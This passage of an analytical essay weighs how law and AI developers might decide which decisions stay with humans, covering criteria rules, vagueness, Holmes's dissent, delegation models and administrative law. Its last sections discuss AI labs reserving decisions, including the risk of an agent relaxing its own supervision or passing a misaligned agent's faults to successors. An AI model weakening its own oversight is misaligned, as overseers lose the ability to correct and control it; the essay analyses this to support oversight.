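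A simple example shows what combining criteria can achieve. Suppose a government takes 100 kinds of decision, and there is good reason for humans to take 20 of them. Twenty-five kinds are irreversible, including 14 of those 20. Eighteen are coercive, including 12 of the 20. Eleven are both, including nine of the 20.

| Rule | Wrongly reserved | Wrongly left out | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
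| Irreversible | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Coercive | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Either | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Both | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The "either" rule reserves every decision that either criterion would reserve alone, including those reserved by mistake, so adding a criterion with "or" can never release a wrongly reserved decision. The "both" rule reserves only decisions that meet both criteria, so adding a criterion with "and" can never recover a decision that the rule missed. Both results hold whatever the numbers are.

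The better rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they are equally bad, "both" does best here, with 13 mistakes. If wrongly leaving a decision to a machine is three times as bad as reserving one needlessly, "either" does better, with a weighted total of 24 against 35 for "both". Someone who thinks an unnecessary human decision does little harm will prefer "either", but a benefit agency with a nine-month queue may not.

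Intermediate rules could require two criteria out of four or give each criterion points. Somebody then has to choose the number or the weights, which is how Canada ended up with a cut-off at 50%. Legislators could also add exceptions until the rule reserved exactly the right decisions, but it would then be a list that doesn't explain why any decision belongs on it.

One criterion is enough to place a decision in the non-delegable core, so the core seems to reserve for humans a parking fine, which is coercive, and the felling of a healthy tree, which is irreversible. Requiring all four criteria would exclude the refusal of housing assistance to Catherine Taylor, because withholding a benefit coerces nobody. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and criminal justice for later work. Their formal principle lists four criteria, but their conclusion says the core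 does not apply to decisions that involve no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence. A council's judgment about which of two charities better deserves a small grant is therefore inside the core under the formal principle but outside it under the conclusion.

### Accountability as the reason behind the core

Engin and colleagues argue that these four kinds of decision belong together because each needs a human who is present when the decision is made, can bear responsibility for it, and can lose their job over it. They leave open whether machines would decide better, so their argument does not weaken as machines improve.

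- Humans wrote the software's rules, so the decision is already human. They reply that people cannot fully specify decisions in the core beforehand, so writing the rules is not the same as taking the decision.
- A second AI system could check the first. They reply that this makes the chain of authority longer without ending it in a person who can answer for the result.
- Software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that it improves the decisions without settling who answers for them.

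The first reply fits only one of the four criteria. Withdrawing a German driver's licence at eight penalty points is coercive, but legislators fully specified that decision in advance, so on this reasoning their authorship should be enough. Either the core contains only decisions that nobody can specify in advance, or the coercion criterion needs a separate justification.

Their main example is Australia's Robodebt scheme. Officials gradually removed human review of automated debt notices, hundreds of thousands of debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that software can make it hard to tell who is responsible, but weaker evidence that a human must decide each case, because the method of calculating the debts was unlawful and an official who followed it would have reached the same figures.

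*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* also covers decisions that are harmless one by one. Removing a single post from a social network rarely threatens anybody's rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a society gets to discuss. For these, Engin and colleagues require somebody to monitor the overall pattern and correct it. The same monitoring would catch the shop that overcharges a million customers by €2 each, without a human checking every bill.

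### Clear cases without a sharp boundary

The charge of arbitrariness often relies on an argument like this one.

1. A decision that could cost someone €200,000 is serious enough for a human.
2. If a decision that could cost someone a certain sum is serious enough, so is one that could cost €1 less.
3. Therefore a decision that could cost someone €1 is serious enough for a human.

This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Someone could also start from €1 and argue upwards, one euro at a time, that no decision is serious enough. Since the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions, the fault probably lies in the second step. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Kit Fine's theory implies that the step fails somewhere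 on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary, although no particular place is the right one. Both theories allow that a €200,000 decision is serious and a €1 decision is not.

A vague criterion can therefore still sort the clear cases, and critics cannot dismiss it merely because nobody can say where it stops applying. But a bank with a €30,000 loan application that falls between the clear cases has to know whether to involve a loan officer, so somebody must make the criterion more precise. A law could also treat the middle range separately, for example by letting the applicant choose between software and a human. This creates two boundaries instead of one, but crossing either one makes less difference.

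### Holmes on night and day

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a well-known defence of precise legal lines in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged a tax of 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage, but nothing if the debt fell due within five years. The company, which had issued $18,805,000 in thirty-year bonds, paid $37,610 in tax and sued to get it back.

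Holmes pointed out that the law has to fix a point between night and day, or between childhood and maturity. The point looks arbitrary by itself, because it could as well be a little to either side. But where a line is needed and logic can't place it exactly, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed similar lines that the U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted. One mine inspection law applied to mines with six workers but not five, and another law required a washroom if 20 miners asked for one but not if 19 did.

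The five justices in the majority noted that a mortgage due in 60 months would be taxed and one due in 59 would not, but their main objection would have applied wherever Kentucky had put the line. They accepted that a state could charge more for a longer loan, but not that it could tax some borrowers and exempt others based on loan length, because recording protected all of them in the same way. They wrote that a "classification good for one purpose may be bad for another". Holmes thought loan length did bear on the exemption, since it roughly separated large bond issues from small loans to people in need. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about whether loan length was an arbitrary basis for the exemption.

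Holmes's argument only partly supports reserving decisions for humans. He was asking when judges should overturn a legislature's line, not why the legislature should choose it. A legislator who wants humans to decide all mortgage refusals above €50,000 cannot justify the rule by saying that judges would let it stand.

He also assumed that there has to be a line. The state must settle whether a 17-year-old can sign a contract, but it does not have to choose between a human decision and a purely automated one for each mortgage, because it could use a smoother law of the kind Kolber describes.

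### What rules and standards cost

Bright-line rules can also be justified by the work they save. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle their content beforehand, whereas people have to work out what a standard means in each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

Suppose a government is deciding which benefit decisions need an official. A rule would cost €2 million to work out and €1 per case to apply. A standard that required an official for "significant" effects would cost €100,000 to write and €15 per case, because somebody would have to assess each one. The rule would be cheaper overall after about 136,000 cases. A department with 300,000 cases a year, like the Canadian one that recalculates unemployment benefits, would reach that number in under six months.

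This calculation leaves out the rule's mistakes. Suppose the rule puts 2% of cases on the wrong side of the line and the standard puts none there, and each mistake costs €500. The mistakes then add €10 per case, and the rule needs 475,000 cases to pay off. If each mistake costs more than €700, the rule never pays off. Saving money is therefore a good reason to draw a rough line through many small decisions, but a poor reason where a misplaced case ruins somebody's life.

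Rules also limit what a decision-maker may consider, which is part of why Schauer values them. This helps when lawmakers do not trust the people who will apply the law. Under the GDPR, a company first judges for itself whether its decision is significant, and if it is, the company would have to pay for a human to be involved. Software could now make that judgement for much less than €15, which weakens the argument that standards are expensive, but a machine would then be deciding which decisions are reserved for humans.

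Many complaints about rules apply only to simple rules. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from whether lawmakers decide its content in advance. German legislators could keep their test of discretion and add that an official must assess "reliability". The rule would be longer, but it would cover the publican's case, and an authority could still apply it by looking up the statute.

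### Lines drawn along the wrong feature

Critics can accept all of this and reply that it justifies only an arbitrary point on a relevant scale. In the paradox of the heap, the number of grains matters, and Holmes could speak of a reasonable mark only because he thought the length of a loan was relevant. Kaplow's comparison requires counting a rule's mistakes, which nobody can do without knowing what the rule is for.

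California's line between employees and contractors shows the difference. It is fairly clear and easy to apply, and it may be a sensible basis for collecting payroll taxes, but it is a poor basis for deciding who gets a human review before losing their work. Britain's rule about sensitive data has a similar fault, and moving either line slightly would not help.

Defenders can sometimes reply that a feature matters as a proxy, which is how the ICRC defends its line between people and objects. This defence depends on whether the proxy is accurate. Contractor status would be a reasonable proxy for how much a worker has to lose if most contractors could replace a lost client within a week, but few people who drive for a single app could do so.

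Critics also argue that even a reasonable cut-off goes out of date. An age of majority can stay the same for decades because children mature at about the same rate in each generation, but software improves much faster. Frequent revision reduces the savings that justified the rule. In the benefit example, an agency with 50,000 cases a year saves €700,000 a year by using the rule, so it needs almost three years to recover the extra €1.9 million spent on writing it. If better software makes the rule obsolete after two years, the standard would have been cheaper.

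This argument applies less to lines that do not exist to prevent errors. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* includes the principles that rules must change as the division of work between humans and machines changes, and that the non-delegable core remains however capable machines become. These principles are compatible because the core is based on accountability.

Lawmakers may also move a line to make compliance cheaper, as Britain did with its version of Article 22, rather than because software has become more accurate. A legislature could guard against this by specifying in advance what evidence would justify moving the line. For example, it might require officials to keep deciding disability claims until a published trial shows that software wrongly refuses fewer people than they do.

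### Delegating by context

Some researchers would judge each delegation on its merits instead of using fixed categories. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse a person, called the principal, who can make a decision herself or let an agent make it. She is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and values. Her choice depends on how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to.

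They show that handing over every possible decision is very demanding. If the agent shares her values, she has to trust its beliefs totally, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also agree with its ranking of the options once she knows what it believes and wants. Unless these conditions are met, she should keep at least one decision.

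That argument for reserving some decision does not depend on dignity, but it does not show which decision to reserve. It also assumes that the principal and the agent both weigh outcomes by their probability and choose the option that is best on average, which neither people nor current AI systems reliably do. Herrmann and colleagues expect delegation to be even harder when the agent's aims are opaque.

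Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may choose whether to open it. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Before deciding, Bob can learn one of the values that is not in the box.

- If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average, so she should let him decide.
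- In the example, Bob values opening the box either 4 points too highly or 3 points too little, with equal probability. He then earns her 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

Bob's information raises Alice's payoff by about 0.33, and his bias lowers it by about 0.42. If his bias were small enough, she would do better to delegate even though their values still differed. The answer can also change if the agent has a wider reach. An agent that can find much better options may be worth using despite a large bias. An agent with good values may still be a bad choice if it is likely to face much worse problems.

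This method needs estimates of accuracy and values that are often missing, though it does not need a general account of what humans should decide. Trying the agent out can supply these estimates, and Herrmann and colleagues describe how a principal could learn by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate. They acknowledge that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A government cannot test an agent on a thousand nuclear crises the way a bank can test software on a thousand small loans, so the method gives the least guidance on the high-stakes decisions where people most want a line.

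Someone also has to decide which cases count as the same context. Software may be excellent at benefit claims in general but poor at claims from people with rare illnesses, so an average over all claims would favour delegating decisions that the agency should keep. Someone like Susienka would have to count the harm to dignity as one more loss for Alice. The method allows that, but it does not determine how large that loss is.

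### Conditions from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than legislators do and may have their own aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo of the University of Oxford draws on the American legal rules that control government agencies. Most of these rules set conditions on delegation.

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance.
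- The agency must give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of afterwards, and must consider all the evidence. Judges can check this even where they could not have made the decision themselves.
- People whom a new rule would affect can comment on it beforehand.

Caputo applies these ideas to companies that develop AI, which have limited resources for attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. He thinks software could reasonably decide where to use those resources if it explained its choices and a human approved any very large shift. Software could also research the threshold at which a new system needs a full risk evaluation, although an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. He still allows for some reserved decisions. Humans might have to design certain things, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, or closely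 supervise their design.

"Major" and "very large" are still matters of degree. But a misplaced cut-off does less damage under these conditions, because Congress can still delegate a major question if it says so clearly. If legislators put a harmless decision on the wrong side, they can correct the mistake with a vote. A ban on machines ever taking major decisions would not allow that correction.

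American law also limits how far an agency may define its own powers. Judges used to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 because it gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight. A similar principle would let software make decisions within its mandate but not set the mandate's limits. German tax offices partly depart from this principle by letting software select most of the returns that officials review.

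The comparison has limits, and Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. American courts have very rarely struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle, so that condition may not restrain much. Agencies also have reasons to obey that software lacks, since Congress can cut their budgets or summon their directors to explain decisions. Sanctions for a bad automated decision have to fall on the people who deployed the software, so these conditions work only if somebody has clearly accepted responsibility for the software.

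### What AI companies keep for humans

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems face the question in their own laboratories, where AI agents now do much of the research. Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development led by its Claude models rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. People still supervise that work and approve its results.

In November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a review of what public documents reveal about these arrangements. Humans still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But it is unclear which of these decisions the companies commit to reserving for humans however capable their agents become. Anthropic has said that it is considering human review and approval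 of certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

Apollo Research suggests that regulators draw up a list for companies to report against. Its candidates include

- approving a costly training run
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- pausing development because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model.

It describes the decisions that matter as those that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Because either feature is enough, this is another "or" rule, and it will probably reserve some decisions needlessly. For example, a training run that wastes $50 million is a severe loss for the company but may not endanger anyone else.

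Weakening the oversight of agents belongs on the list for a different reason. An agent that decided whether to relax its own supervision would have a conflict of interest. Agents that decide how to train or evaluate their successors may be in a similar position, and Apollo Research warns that a misaligned agent could pass on its faults to them. Whether a decision changes the supervision of the system that makes it is usually a yes-or-no question, so this criterion hardly needs a cut-off. However, it covers only a few decisions and doesn't justify keeping humans in charge of loans or prison sentences. The conflict of interest would also matter less if developers could verify their agents' goals.

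Competition makes voluntary commitments hard to keep. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, one of which goes to human decisions. If agents do the other nine weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, and human decisions take up more than half of that time. Each reserved decision now looks like the main obstacle, even though it takes no longer than before. A company that handed these decisions to agents could move much faster than one that did not.

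Companies could also keep their commitments in name only, by having a human approve whatever an agent proposes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore proposes that companies report how many deliberately flawed proposals their staff reject. A bank could test its loan officers the same way. American airport security already tests its screeners by showing images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens and measuring how many they spot.
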